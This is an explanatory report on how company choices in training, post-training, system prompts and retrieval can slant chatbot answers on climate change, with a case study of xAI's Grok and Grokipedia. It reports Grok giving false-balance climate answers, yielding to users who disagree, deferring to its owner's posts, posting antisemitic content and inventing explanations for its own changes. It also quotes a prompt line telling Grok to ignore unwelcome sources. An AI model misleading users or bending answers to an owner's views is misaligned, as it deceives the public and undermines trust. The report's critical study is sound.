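# How developers' values and commercial interests can distort what AI systems tell the public about climate change

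## How a company's choices reach a chatbot's answer

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok run on large language models, which are programs that companies train on large amounts of text to predict and produce language. People now ask chatbots many of the questions they once typed into search engines, including questions about climate change. *Climate Change Communication in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Schäfer, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a seven-country survey in which 62% of ChatGPT users relied on the chatbot for science-related questions by 2024.

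A search engine lists pages from many publishers, while a chatbot gives a single answer that several parties have had a chance to shape. The most powerful of them is the developer, the company that trains the model and sets its default behaviour. An operator is a company, group or person that builds a service on a developer's model and adds its own instructions. Steering means changing a system's answers on purpose, and either party can do it at any stage from training to the displayed reply. Answers also become distorted without steering, and the two cases can look identical from the outside.

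### What a sound answer would contain

Take one question and follow it through the machinery: "Is climate change an urgent threat?"

Some questions about climate change are matters of fact. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, concluded in 2021 that human influence has unequivocally warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land, mainly through the burning of fossil fuels. More than 700 authors and thousands of expert reviewers worked on the assessment cycle behind this conclusion, drawing on tens of thousands of articles. Mark Lynas, Benjamin Houlton and Simon Perry sampled 3,000 climate papers published since 2012 and found four that were sceptical of human-caused warming. In its 2023 synthesis report, the IPCC also stated with "very high confidence" that climate change is a threat to human well-being and planetary health.

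The word "urgent" is harder, because it joins a finding to a goal. The University of Cambridge's *Emissions and evasions* (2023) summarises IPCC forecasts that limiting warming to 1.5°C requires immediate action. Science can support that conditional statement, but informed people disagree on the policy questions of whether a country should accept the cost of a given limit and whether it should meet that limit with a carbon tax, nuclear power or regulation. A chatbot should therefore set out several views on carbon taxes, but it should not give equal room to different views on whether people are warming the planet.

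Most of the ways a chatbot's answer can mislead do not require a false statement. Some answers do contain one, such as "The planet stopped warming in 1998." False balance presents a well-supported finding and a poorly supported objection as if they had equal standing, as in "Some scientists see an urgent threat, while others point to natural cycles." That sentence misleads even though both views have supporters. Omission leaves out what the reader needs, such as the role of fossil fuels. Favourable framing presents accurate facts in a flattering way, for example by opening an answer about an oil company with its solar farms. Making a company or product look better for the climate than the evidence supports is usually called greenwashing. Choice of sources can slant an answer that quotes every source correctly, for example if it relies on an industry institute's briefing when an IPCC chapter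 was available.

These forms overlap with the qualities that researchers already use to judge climate answers. In *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information*, Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) put 300 questions to several models and had three people with relevant education rate each reply. The raters scored accuracy, completeness, specificity and the handling of uncertainty separately from style, clarity, correct language and tone. In one round GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, got 4.34 for clarity, 3.77 for accuracy and 2.72 for completeness. The researchers had asked for replies of three or four sentences, which probably lowered the completeness score, and results from 2023 models may not hold for today's. Even so, fluent but incomplete answers were common before anyone tried to slant them, so an omission alone is poor evidence of intent.

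### Training text

Developers first train a model to predict missing or following words in an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. After this training, the model assigns a probability to every possible reply to the question about urgency. A reply in line with the consensus will be likely if the text was mostly IPCC summaries and science journalism, and somewhat less likely if it included many blogs about natural cycles.

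Newspapers, government agencies, bloggers and Wikipedia contributors write the text that a chatbot is trained on, and the developer decides which of it to use. Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Search Engines*, warn that a developer may select training data so that the model defends a certain opinion. Their example is the Chinese model DeepSeek, whose replies deny human rights abuses against the Uyghurs. The example shows that a model's output can be slanted, but it is weaker evidence that data selection is the cause, since later training or a hidden instruction could produce the same replies. Sadeddine and colleagues also describe how outsiders can "poison" a model by publishing masses of misleading pages that they expect developers to collect.

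Outsiders can see almost none of these choices. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on what they disclose and found that training data was among the subjects on which they were most opaque. The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, though the indicators and the list of companies had both changed. IBM scored 95, while Midjourney and xAI, the developer of Grok, tied for the lowest score at 14.

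### Post-training, and a formula

After its first training, a model is a poor assistant, so the developer teaches it which answers are preferred, a stage called post-training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure. The model produces pairs of answers to the same question, and human raters pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from those choices to score any answer. The developer then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour.

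If that adjustment works perfectly, the result follows a simple rule:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The probability of each possible answer is its value on the right-hand side divided by the total for all possible answers, so the probabilities add up to 1. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the model's earlier behaviour, so a smaller β lets the reward change the model more.

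In a hypothetical case, a model asked whether climate change is an urgent threat gives the consensus answer 90% of the time and a false-balance answer 10% of the time. The raters' reward is 3β higher for the false-balance answer. Only the difference in reward matters, so the consensus answer's reward can be set to zero, which leaves its weight at 0.9. The weight of the false-balance answer becomes 0.1 × e³, or about 2.01. Dividing each weight by their total, 2.91, gives new shares of about 31% for the consensus answer and 69% for false balance.

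A mild preference among raters for answers that sound even-handed would be enough to raise a chatbot's rate of false-balance answers from 10% to 69%, even if the raters' instructions never mentioned climate. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a common way to turn choices into rewards, the gap in reward between two answers determines how often raters prefer one to the other. If β is 0.1, the 3β gap that produces this increase is 0.3, which corresponds to raters choosing the false-balance answer about 57 times in 100.

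With the gap still at 0.3, false balance makes up 98% of replies if β is halved to 0.05, and 23% if β is raised to 0.3. As β approaches zero, the answers with the highest reward crowd out everything else the earlier model could produce, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. If false balance had started at 0.1% of replies instead of 10%, the original gap of 3β would have raised it to only about 2%, because a moderate reward can't make an answer common if the training text made it nearly impossible. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as an update of the model's prior behaviour using evidence from the reward.

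*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that many training methods in use optimise only an approximation of this objective. A developer can also reset the anchor, so that each round of training penalises distance from the latest version of the model instead of the original. By the argument in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), *k* such rounds are equivalent in theory to dividing β by *k*. Three rounds with a gap of β each would then move the hypothetical model as far as one round with a gap of 3β. For these reasons, the 69% is best taken as a guide to the direction and rough size of the shift.

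The developer controls nearly every part of this process. It writes the raters' guidelines, chooses and pays the raters and picks the training questions, and Korbak and colleagues note that unintended bias can enter at each of these steps. Raters also often disagree; in the studies Korbak and colleagues cite, pairs of raters agreed about 70% of the time. A guideline such as "prefer answers that give both sides of a political controversy" would be sensible for a question about carbon taxes but harmful for one about the cause of warming, and a hurried rater may not distinguish between them. Some developers publish general principles for their models' behaviour, but companies usually keep the ratings, the reward model and the value of β private.

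### System prompt

Training a model is slow and expensive, but a company can write a system prompt in minutes. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message, and the user usually does not see it. The instruction "Present several perspectives on environmental controversies" would be enough to change the answer to our question.

Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance?*, describe a hierarchy of instructions in which the developer's baseline rules rank highest, followed by the operator's instructions and then the user's preferences. An operator might be a bank, a school or an oil company. It might also be an individual, since OpenAI's custom GPTs let ordinary users write system prompts. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) calls these users "novice developers". A reply can therefore reflect the wishes of several parties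 who cannot fully see one another's instructions.

These instructions can have large effects. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) gave models one prompt favouring government power and another favouring individual rights, then compared how far the models endorsed limits on rights. In English the difference averaged 3.10, on a measure where a value near 4 marks a very large shift, and it varied widely between models. The figure does not carry over to climate, because the subject was human rights and the prompts openly took sides. Bulian and colleagues tested a milder change on climate questions. When they added a description of their quality criteria to GPT-4's instructions, its completeness score rose from 2.72 to 2.97.

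Most developers keep their system prompts confidential, according to Neumann and colleagues, though some publish them. A published prompt is good evidence of what a company wanted but weaker evidence of what its chatbot will answer. The company can revise the prompt at short notice, as xAI has done with Grok, so the published version may be out of date. Including an instruction also does not guarantee that the chatbot will follow it, and Neumann and colleagues found conflicting claims across 287 research papers about what system prompts can achieve.

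### Retrieval and display

Many chatbots rely on retrieval as well as training. In retrieval, software looks up web pages, posts or documents and adds them to the model's input. A reply about the urgency of climate change may therefore be largely a summary of the five or ten pages the software found. If those pages are poor, even a very well-trained model can give a poor answer.

Publishers write the pages a chatbot retrieves and can tailor them to be found. The developer chooses the search index and the ranking, and an operator can point the chatbot at its own library. Readers can often see the sources a reply cites, which makes retrieval easier to check than training, but they cannot see which pages the ranking left out. A model may also misrepresent the source it cites, as Sadeddine and colleagues observe.

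The last stage is what appears on the user's screen. A company can place a filter between the model and the reader to withhold certain replies. Sadeddine and colleagues describe developers training a separate, smaller model for this job, chiefly to stop harmful output. The company also decides whether to attach a warning, which links to put first, what follow-up questions to suggest and whether to show an advertisement beside the text. An accurate paragraph on the urgency of cutting emissions reads differently above an oil company's advertisement for its climate work. This is the only stage that anybody can observe, but each person sees only their own screen, so an outsider has to collect many replies from many accounts to learn whether other users get something different.

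### Four causes of the same sentence

Suppose the chatbot replies that "scientists remain divided on how urgent the problem is". There are at least four explanations for that sentence.

A distorted answer about climate change may reflect the developer's values: an owner or a senior employee thinks that concern about the climate is overblown and has the guidelines or the system prompt written accordingly. It may instead reflect commercial interest, perhaps because energy firms are large customers or because the company would rather not annoy half of its users. People outside the company would see the same answer in either case. The distortion may also come from an operator, or from an outsider who has seeded the web with misleading pages, with aims that the developer does not share. Or it may be an unintended error, caused by outdated text or by raters who liked a balanced tone. Sycophancy,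 a model's tendency to agree with the user rather than keep to the facts, is another error of this kind. Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026) reports that leading models answer most climate questions correctly but often give way when a user disagrees.

A developer's influence on a chatbot's answers is hard to separate from the influence of the training text. For *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures, without hinting that they were looking for opinions. In a fresh conversation, they had each model rate how favourable its own description was. Models from different regions differed in ways that tracked the politics of those regions, and the researchers conclude that a model's stance appears to reflect the worldview of its creators. But across the models, questions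 in English, French or Spanish also drew relatively more favourable descriptions of figures associated with environmentalism than questions in other languages did. The developer stays the same when the user switches language, so part of the pattern probably comes from the text available in each language. The researchers also write that design choices can build in a viewpoint "intentionally or inadvertently".

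Testing a chatbot's answers can show that they are distorted, and can sometimes narrow down the stage at which the distortion was introduced. Showing that someone intended the distortion takes different evidence: a leaked or published instruction, a rater guideline, a contract, a statement by the person responsible, or a sudden change in the answers that coincides with one of these.

### Why people expect attempts

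Suspicion about climate answers in particular has a history, most of it concerning oil. Exxon's own scientists were forecasting global warming from the late 1970s, while the company stressed uncertainty in public. In a 2023 paper in *Science*, Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes compared those forecasts with later temperatures and judged between 63% and 83% of them accurate.

From 1989 to 2002, oil, coal and car companies backed the Global Climate Coalition, which lobbied against limits on emissions and questioned the science behind them. In 1998 a group convened by the American Petroleum Institute, including people from Exxon and Chevron, drafted a plan to recruit scientists and reach journalists. The drafters wrote that victory would come when average citizens recognised "uncertainties in climate science". In 2006 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science,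 complained to ExxonMobil that it had given $2.9 million in 2005 to 39 outside groups that misrepresented climate science. ExxonMobil said in 2008 that it would stop funding several such groups.

Much of what the industry paid for was false balance. It did not have to win the argument about warming as long as the public believed the argument was unsettled. A chatbot that reports a division among scientists would serve that purpose at very little cost.

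More recently, fossil fuel companies have leaned towards omission and favourable framing. The University of Cambridge describes a study of nearly 700,000 social media posts from 2014 to 2021 by fossil fuel companies, intergovernmental bodies and campaign groups. The companies rarely changed what they posted after storms, droughts or wildfires, and were more likely to join discussions of corporate sustainability. The International Panel on the Information Environment's review of 300 studies still lists fossil fuel companies among the major sources of climate falsehoods, according to The Daily Climate's *Falsehoods about climate change slow action and deepen the crisis*.

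None of this is evidence about any particular chatbot. In a 2026 review of the research, Schäfer and colleagues say that researchers have yet to investigate whether and how organisations deliberately use AI to amplify climate misinformation.

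## Grok: an owner's views and a chatbot's climate answers

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023. It answers questions in its own app and in public posts on the social network X, which xAI took over in March 2025. The same company trains the model, writes its instructions and owns the network whose posts it searches. Musk complains publicly about Grok's answers, and xAI has published many of the instructions it wrote after his complaints. This gives outsiders an unusually close view of the attempts to steer Grok.

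There is good evidence that xAI's instructions changed Grok's political answers. In the spring of 2025, Grok's answers about climate change also shifted, but the evidence that anyone at xAI intended that shift is much weaker.

### From a warning to "depends on perspective"

Musk had advertised Grok as a chatbot that was not "woke", but soon after its launch in late 2023 it gave users progressive answers on climate change and social justice. The researcher David Rozado ran it through a political test and placed it slightly to the left of ChatGPT. Musk replied that xAI would act to move Grok "closer to politically neutral".

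More than a year later, Grok's climate answers were still in line with the scientific consensus. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) reports that Grok 3's answers included warnings about climate change in the first week after its release on 17 February 2025. By 13 April, The Decoder was getting a different reply, in which the "threat level" of climate change "depends on perspective and priorities". ChatGPT's answers still emphasised the scientific consensus.

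In May, Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist at Texas A&M University who has tested chatbots for years, asked Grok whether climate change is an urgent threat to the planet. Grok cited the risks described by the US agencies NASA and NOAA alongside claims from people who play those risks down. A reporter for E&E News, an energy and environment news service, asked Grok the same question three times over several days. *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points*, Scientific American's reprint of the E&E story, gives the replies. The first called climate change "a serious threat with urgent aspects" but added that its immediacy "depends on perspective, geography, and timeframe". The second reply referred to "extreme rhetoric on both sides" and rejected both "we're all gonna die" and "it's all a hoax". According to the third, the planet would endure, while farming,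 economies and vulnerable species faced the most immediate risks, a point that many scientists would accept. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini both simply answered yes.

Much of what Grok wrote is defensible when each statement is taken alone. The effects of warming do vary with geography. Grok also cited the Danish writer Bjørn Lomborg's argument that adaptation is cheaper than drastic cuts in emissions, a policy question on which several views deserve room. But pairing an exaggeration with a denial makes it seem moderate to reject both, and leaves the reader with no idea where the research stands. Grok also wrote that some models show "gradual changes over centuries, not imminent collapse", which would leave time for technologies such as carbon capture. According to the IPCC's forecasts, holding warming to 1.5°C requires immediate action. Dessler called many of the arguments "well trodden denier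 talking points".

The only figure for how often this happened comes from Théo Alves Da Costa, an AI engineer and president of Data for Good, a French nonprofit. He told E&E News that Grok produced misleading claims about 10% of the time and that no other major model did so. His examples included claims about solar cycles and natural variability, and conspiracy stories about the IPCC. Scientific American does not report how many questions were asked or what counted as misleading, and Data for Good does not seem to have published its method.

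The figure is hard to use without those details. Five misleading answers out of 50 would be compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 21%, while 100 out of 1,000 would narrow the range to between 8% and 12%. The choice of questions could matter even more, because a chatbot will mention solar cycles far more often when asked for the best arguments against climate policy than when asked to explain the greenhouse effect.

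### What xAI told Grok, and what Musk had said first

In February 2025, less than a week after its release, Grok 3 was naming Musk as the biggest spreader of misinformation on X. Users then found a new line in its system prompt: "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." This instructed the model to discard retrieved pages because of their conclusions, regardless of the quality of their evidence.

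Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, confirmed that the line was real. He blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and had changed the prompt without asking anyone, and said that "Elon was not involved at any point", as Fortune (2025) reported. xAI removed the line after users pointed it out. Babuschkin presented the visible prompt as a sign of openness, although The Decoder noted that the prompt included an instruction never to display it. If Babuschkin's account is right, one employee could change what a widely used chatbot treated as evidence without the company's review catching it, and could just as easily have told Grok to ignore a climate agency.

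By April, Grok had again stopped naming Musk and Trump, and this time no one produced an instruction that explained the change. The Decoder rephrased the question and got the same new answer from both Grok 2 and Grok 3, which it took as a sign that the change was intentional.

A second unauthorised edit came to light in May. A member of staff had added a passage about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, and Grok began raising the subject in reply to unrelated questions. TechCentral reported that xAI responded by promising to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that the prompt that month included an instruction not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media.

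Musk had been making much the same point for months. In a February post he called the "woke mind virus" in AI perhaps "the biggest existential danger to humanity" and admitted it was hard to remove even from Grok. When the psychologist and commentator Jordan Peterson complained that Grok was giving him "woke" answers, Musk blamed the internet it was trained on, which he said was "overrun with woke nonsense". In June a user objected when Grok said that right-wing violence in the United States "tends to be more deadly", a claim several studies support. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. In July xAI changed Grok's prompt four times in ten days.

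### The New York Times test

In September 2025 the *New York Times* published a test of the effects of these changes. Its reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago. They used Grok's API, the interface for software developers, and gave the model the system prompts that xAI had used at different dates, which in effect recreated the older versions. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes the method and dates the changes. heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* also covers what happened just after 8 July, when Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

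| Date (2025) | Change to the instructions | Grok's answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| May | Do not defer automatically to mainstream authority or media | Declines to say whether the left or the right has been more violent since 2016 |
| 6 July | Assume that viewpoints from the media are biased; do not avoid "politically incorrect" claims that are well substantiated | Links the left with more violent incidents |
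| After the posts of 8 July | xAI removes the "politically incorrect" line | Answers swing left; the number of genders is "potentially infinite" |
| 11 July | Do not "blindly trust" secondary sources such as the mainstream media | Answers swing right; there are two genders, and the earlier idea is "subjective fluff" |

On 15 July xAI restored an earlier prompt that again allowed "politically incorrect" answers. (Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a nonprofit that explains AI to the public, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the first July change came on Monday the 7th.)

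By 11 July, Grok's answers had moved right on more than half of the 41 questions, mainly those about government and the economy. They had moved left on about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to FlowingData. That is at least 21 shifts to the right and about 14 to the left. This count is weak evidence on its own, because if each of 35 answers had been equally likely to move either way, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 14 would occur about three times in ten.

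The shifts in July are more convincing. Training text does not change from one week to the next, but Grok's answers moved left when xAI withdrew an instruction and right again when it wrote a new one. The reporters also tested "Unprompted Grok", a version xAI sells to businesses without these editorial instructions. Its answers to the same questions were much more neutral than the public version's, and close to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. The Decoder concludes that the public Grok's slant is a deliberate editorial choice for the audience on X.

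When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk called this an "idiotic response", as eWeek's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025) reports, and promised a fix by morning. The new answer was "low fertility rates", which WBUR's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) notes is a concern Musk has long expressed in public. This sequence is about as close to proof of intent as an outsider can get without seeing the company's internal messages.

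These examples are about violence, gender and birth rates, not climate. The test also measures only the effect of the prompt and leaves out any changes xAI made by retraining. Grok 4 replaced Grok 3 on 9 July, in the middle of the sequence.

### xAI's defence

xAI describes its aims as "political neutrality" and "maximally truth-seeking" answers. The argument behind this is better than the episodes of July 2025 make it look. A model that has learned from the web picks up whatever slant the web has, and its developer then adds preferences of its own. Buyl and colleagues' comparison of models from different regions points the same way. If every chatbot has a slant, a company that corrects one is doing what its rivals do, only more openly. Musk's supporters, who had long complained that Grok was too liberal, saw the changes as repairs of this kind. On their view, an answer that sets Lomborg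 beside NASA restores an opinion that other chatbots leave out.

Some of xAI's instructions support this reading. The July line allowed "politically incorrect" claims only if they were well substantiated. Later that month, after users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before giving an opinion, xAI added a line requiring answers to come from independent analysis, not the stated beliefs of Musk or the company. A third of the answers also moved left, which is hard to explain if the aim was to make Grok consistently conservative, unless the effort failed.

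People disagree about how much correction Grok needed. In Rozado's test, the first version scored to the left of ChatGPT, and The Decoder mentions research with the same result for Grok 2, but Hansen told Quiroz-Gutierrez that Grok had always leaned further right than other chatbots. It is also unclear who ordered each change, and Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote in July that it was unclear whether Musk was driving them.

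The defence works better for some questions than others. Many questions in a political survey, such as how large a government should be, have no correct answer, and a company can reasonably try to keep its chatbot near the middle. But the cause of global warming has a correct answer, and a chatbot that moves towards the middle of public opinion on it moves away from the evidence. On such questions, the instructions to be "truth-seeking" and "politically neutral" conflict, and a model given both has to favour one.

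### How a political instruction could reach a climate answer

None of the prompt lines that reporters quoted mentions climate, but they could still have changed Grok's climate answers. NASA, NOAA and the IPCC are mainstream authorities, and much of what the public reads about their findings comes from the media that xAI told Grok to distrust.

In the prompt with the two July lines, xAI also told Grok to find "a distribution of sources that represents all parties/stakeholders" when a controversial question called for a search. Applied to the cause of warming, that instruction produces false balance, because it selects sources by party rather than by weight of evidence. Ten papers drawn at random from Lynas, Houlton and Perry's sample, in which four of 3,000 were sceptical, would include a sceptical one about once in 75 draws, whereas a search that gave two "parties" equal room would return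 five sceptical papers every time.

This route depends on the model already treating climate change as controversial, and it cannot explain the earliest hedging. Grok was already answering that the threat "depends on perspective" on 13 April, about a month before xAI began to publish its prompts and almost three months before the July lines. An unpublished prompt may have contained something similar, or xAI may have done further post-training after releasing Grok 3. The model's original training is a less likely cause, because Grok 3 was warning about the climate in February.

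### How good is the climate evidence?

Branch's *What We're Up Against* records that Dessler, who noticed the shift, speculated that Grok 3 "was specifically programmed" to give a both-sides response. When the E&E reporter asked Grok about the change in tone, it replied that xAI had tried to make it politically neutral, and that this might give more room to minority opinions such as doubts about climate change. The Daily Climate's summary of the story, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot downplays climate risks, boosting fringe views*, said that Grok's developers "admit" the adjustment. The apparent admission came from the chatbot, not from xAI, which did not respond to E&E's request for comment.

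A chatbot has no reliable memory of its developer's decisions. When a user asks why it changed, it generates a plausible explanation from its training text, its instructions and whatever it retrieves, and by May 2025 there was plenty of commentary about Musk and Grok for it to use. These explanations are sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Grok's replies that it had instructions about South Africa came at a time when its prompt did contain such a passage. But when X briefly suspended Grok's account in August 2025, its replies attributed the suspension to its comments on Gaza, and Musk answered that the suspension was an error and that "Grok doesn't actually know why it was suspended". Only the prompt or some other company record can show whether an explanation is correct.

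The samples were small: one question from Dessler, three attempts by a reporter and a check by The Decoder. Chatbots vary their replies, so a single odd answer would mean little. But people working separately got similar hedging in April and in May, while ChatGPT and Gemini gave plain answers. These results are enough to believe that Grok was hedging, though they don't show how often it did so across the range of climate questions.

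Grok's use of posts from X is a serious rival explanation. Grok draws on some of these posts when it answers, and Scientific American points out that X carries a great deal of climate denial. This would also account for the contrast with ChatGPT and Gemini, which do not rely on X in the same way. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, Czopek (2025) concluded that Grok's training, its instructions and the material it gathered had probably all contributed to its antisemitic posts in July. The same may be true of its climate answers. The company that owns X still chose to have Grok retrieve posts from it, but it could have done so for speed or publicity without wanting to slant the answers.

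An owner's opinions can also influence a chatbot's answers without an instruction. In July 2025 the news agency AFP found that Grok 4 consulted Musk's posts on some questions, such as whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine, though not on most. According to SpaceDaily, which carried the report, Grok responded that it had no instructions to do so. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, xAI said the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own and, because xAI had made it, searched for what the company or Musk had said. If that is accurate, Grok followed its owner's views in those answers without being instructed to.

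Musk's record doesn't make clear what Grok would say about climate if it followed his views. He runs an electric car company and has paid for a carbon removal prize, but he also helped to elect Donald Trump, who calls global warming a hoax, and xAI powers data centres with gas turbines. The complaints that preceded the prompt changes were about "woke" answers and the media. The most likely explanation is therefore that xAI pushed Grok away from mainstream sources for political reasons, X supplied the alternatives, and climate science was affected as a side effect, along with other mainstream subjects. The *Times* method could test this directly by asking the same rebuilt versions the question about urgency with X search switched on and off.

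Such a test would depend on xAI's published prompts being complete, and they have not always been. xAI blamed the July failure on an instruction that included the words "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison could not find that text in the history of the published prompts. He noted that xAI updated the collection by hand and urged it to automate the updates. In October 2025 xAI still listed a public collection of prompts for the Grok assistant and the bot on X. But in 2026 Willison described Anthropic as the only major AI lab that publishes the prompts of its chat systems, so either xAI had stopped maintaining its collection or he no longer thought it counted.

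### Grok in late 2026

xAI no longer exists as a separate company. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, acquired it in February 2026 and sold shares to the public in June. In July the AI business became SpaceXAI, as Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, reported. In October Musk announced another new name, SpaceXSI, after President Trump had called for the term "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Chu (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*. Musk is SpaceX's chief executive, so the person whose complaints preceded the changes of 2025 is still in charge, now with outside shareholders.

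The climate answers seem to have recovered before the sale. In November 2025 the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather, who often argues with sceptics on X, watched users ask Grok to settle disputes and get answers they did not want. In *Consensus machines*, Hausfather (2025) judged Grok "surprisingly consistent" in giving accurate answers on climate change, vaccines and evolution, even though its developers had tried to make its output fit their ideology. His judgement rested on observation rather than a count, and it is in tension with a test by the campaign group Global Witness, reported by The Nerve, in which Grok's list of climate "truth-tellers" included known spreaders of misinformation.

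Hausfather thinks heavy steering may not last, for commercial reasons. The July instruction was a small change, but the phrase "politically incorrect" is associated with racist and antisemitic writing in the training text, so the model produced that kind of writing too. Few large companies want their brand associated with "MechaHitler". He expects the most powerful models to stay close to expert opinion and second-tier ones to become more slanted. He also allows that developers may learn to steer a model on one topic without damaging its answers on others. He cites Grok, which by then behaved reasonably until someone asked about its owner. That month it was telling users that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. xAI had also launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok, in October.

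The company has released five versions since Hausfather wrote, most recently Grok 4.7 in September 2026, and there is little evidence of how they handle climate questions. UNESCO and University College London tested up to 33 leading models in 13 languages and presented the results at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026, Global Issues reported. Their main finding describes the best models as a group, so it may not apply to Grok, which was the exception in its group in 2025. If Grok 4.7 gives way to users who disagree, as those models often did, the effect would be unusually visible, because users argue with it on X in threads that others can read.

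## Grokipedia: an encyclopedia written by one company's model

Grokipedia is an online encyclopedia that Grok writes and edits. xAI launched it on 27 October 2025 with 885,279 articles, and by August 2026 it had more than six million, according to its home page. A chatbot's replies vary from one attempt to the next, which is partly why nobody has a good figure for how often Grok hedged about climate change in 2025. Every reader sees the same encyclopedia article until it is edited, so researchers have been able to compare Grokipedia with Wikipedia on a large scale.

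Musk presented Grokipedia as a correction to Wikipedia, which he had nicknamed "Wokepedia" and called an "extension of legacy media propaganda". He said Grokipedia's goal would be "the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth". He had made the same complaint about the media before xAI changed Grok's instructions that summer.

### How Grok writes and corrects an article

*Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026) reports Musk as saying that programmers had told Grok to work through Wikipedia's million most-read articles, adding, changing and removing material. Wikipedia's licence allows such copying if the copy credits the source. At launch, 56% of Grokipedia's articles carried a notice that Grok had adapted them from Wikipedia. The rest had no notice and differed more from Wikipedia's versions. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) suggests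 that xAI gave Grok different instructions for the two groups, but the company has said little about how the system works.

Readers can highlight a passage and propose a correction, but only Grok can make the change. A writer for Prospect whose entry gave a false subtitle for his first book had to submit a citation and wait for Grok to check it. In *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, DiResta and Robertson (2026) use data collected by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism to report that the median suggestion got a decision in about three minutes in the early months. By about January 2026, Grok was making more edits on its own initiative than at readers' request. On 24 April, Grokipedia stopped reviewing suggestions without announcing it, and 13,002 were waiting by August. Updates resumed in late September.

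Wikipedia's three main rules require its volunteers to write from a neutral point of view, make claims that readers can verify, and leave out original research. Anyone can edit most articles, and the site keeps a public history of every change. Editors argue over disputed passages on public "talk pages". They also maintain a list that rates the reliability of 880 frequently discussed sources, and for scientific subjects they strongly prefer academic reviews of the literature. Articles can still contain errors or bias, but readers can find out who wrote a sentence and who objected to it.

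Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, checked his entries in Grokipedia and Wikipedia. Grokipedia's 5,600-word article was labeled "fact-checked by Grok" and contained 32 errors, or about one every 175 words. He found none in Wikipedia's 700-word article. A second Grokipedia entry merged him with a baseball player of the same name. One biography is a tiny sample, but few readers could have checked it as thoroughly as he did.

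### The two articles on climate change

Grokipedia and Wikipedia agree on the cause of warming. A week after Grokipedia's launch, Waldman (2025) reported in *Musk version of Wikipedia takes different tack on climate* that it recognised the burning of fossil fuels as the root cause but gave contrarian views a platform. Climate Action Against Disinformation (CAAD), a coalition of campaign groups, published a fuller comparison on 20 November in its newsletter *COP LOOK LISTEN ISSUE 09* (2025).

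Grokipedia's article on climate change frequently cited NASA, NOAA and the IPCC, and CAAD thought it looked credible at first glance. Its section "Controversies and Alternative Views" attacked a 2013 study which found that 97% of the climate papers that took a position attributed warming to people. Criticism of the study's methods is legitimate, but other research also supports the scientific consensus, including the later sample that Lynas, Houlton and Perry analyzed. Treating the 97% figure as a live controversy about the science therefore creates false balance, even in an article that has already stated the cause of warming correctly.

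The article also used the Substack newsletter of Roger Pielke, a political scientist, to play down the severity of climate disasters. This case is harder to judge because Pielke accepts that people are warming the planet, and researchers do argue about how much of the rising cost of disasters comes from climate change and how much from building in exposed places. But a personal newsletter is a weak source because it has no reviewers. Wikipedia's article contained nearly 200 references to the IPCC.

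CAAD concludes that Grokipedia is "deliberately selling doubt". Musk's stated purpose shows that xAI set out to change the information readers get from Wikipedia, but nobody has produced an instruction to Grok about climate. Other articles suggest that the emphasis on criticism isn't limited to climate. Grokipedia's entry on the Sustainable Development Goals, the United Nations' targets for 2030, introduced "controversy" in its third paragraph, where half the citations were to a magazine's list article and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Triedman and Mantzarlis noticed that Grok's edits to articles about politicians also seemed to make controversies more prominent. A broad instruction to add criticism could have produced all of these passages, including the one on climate.

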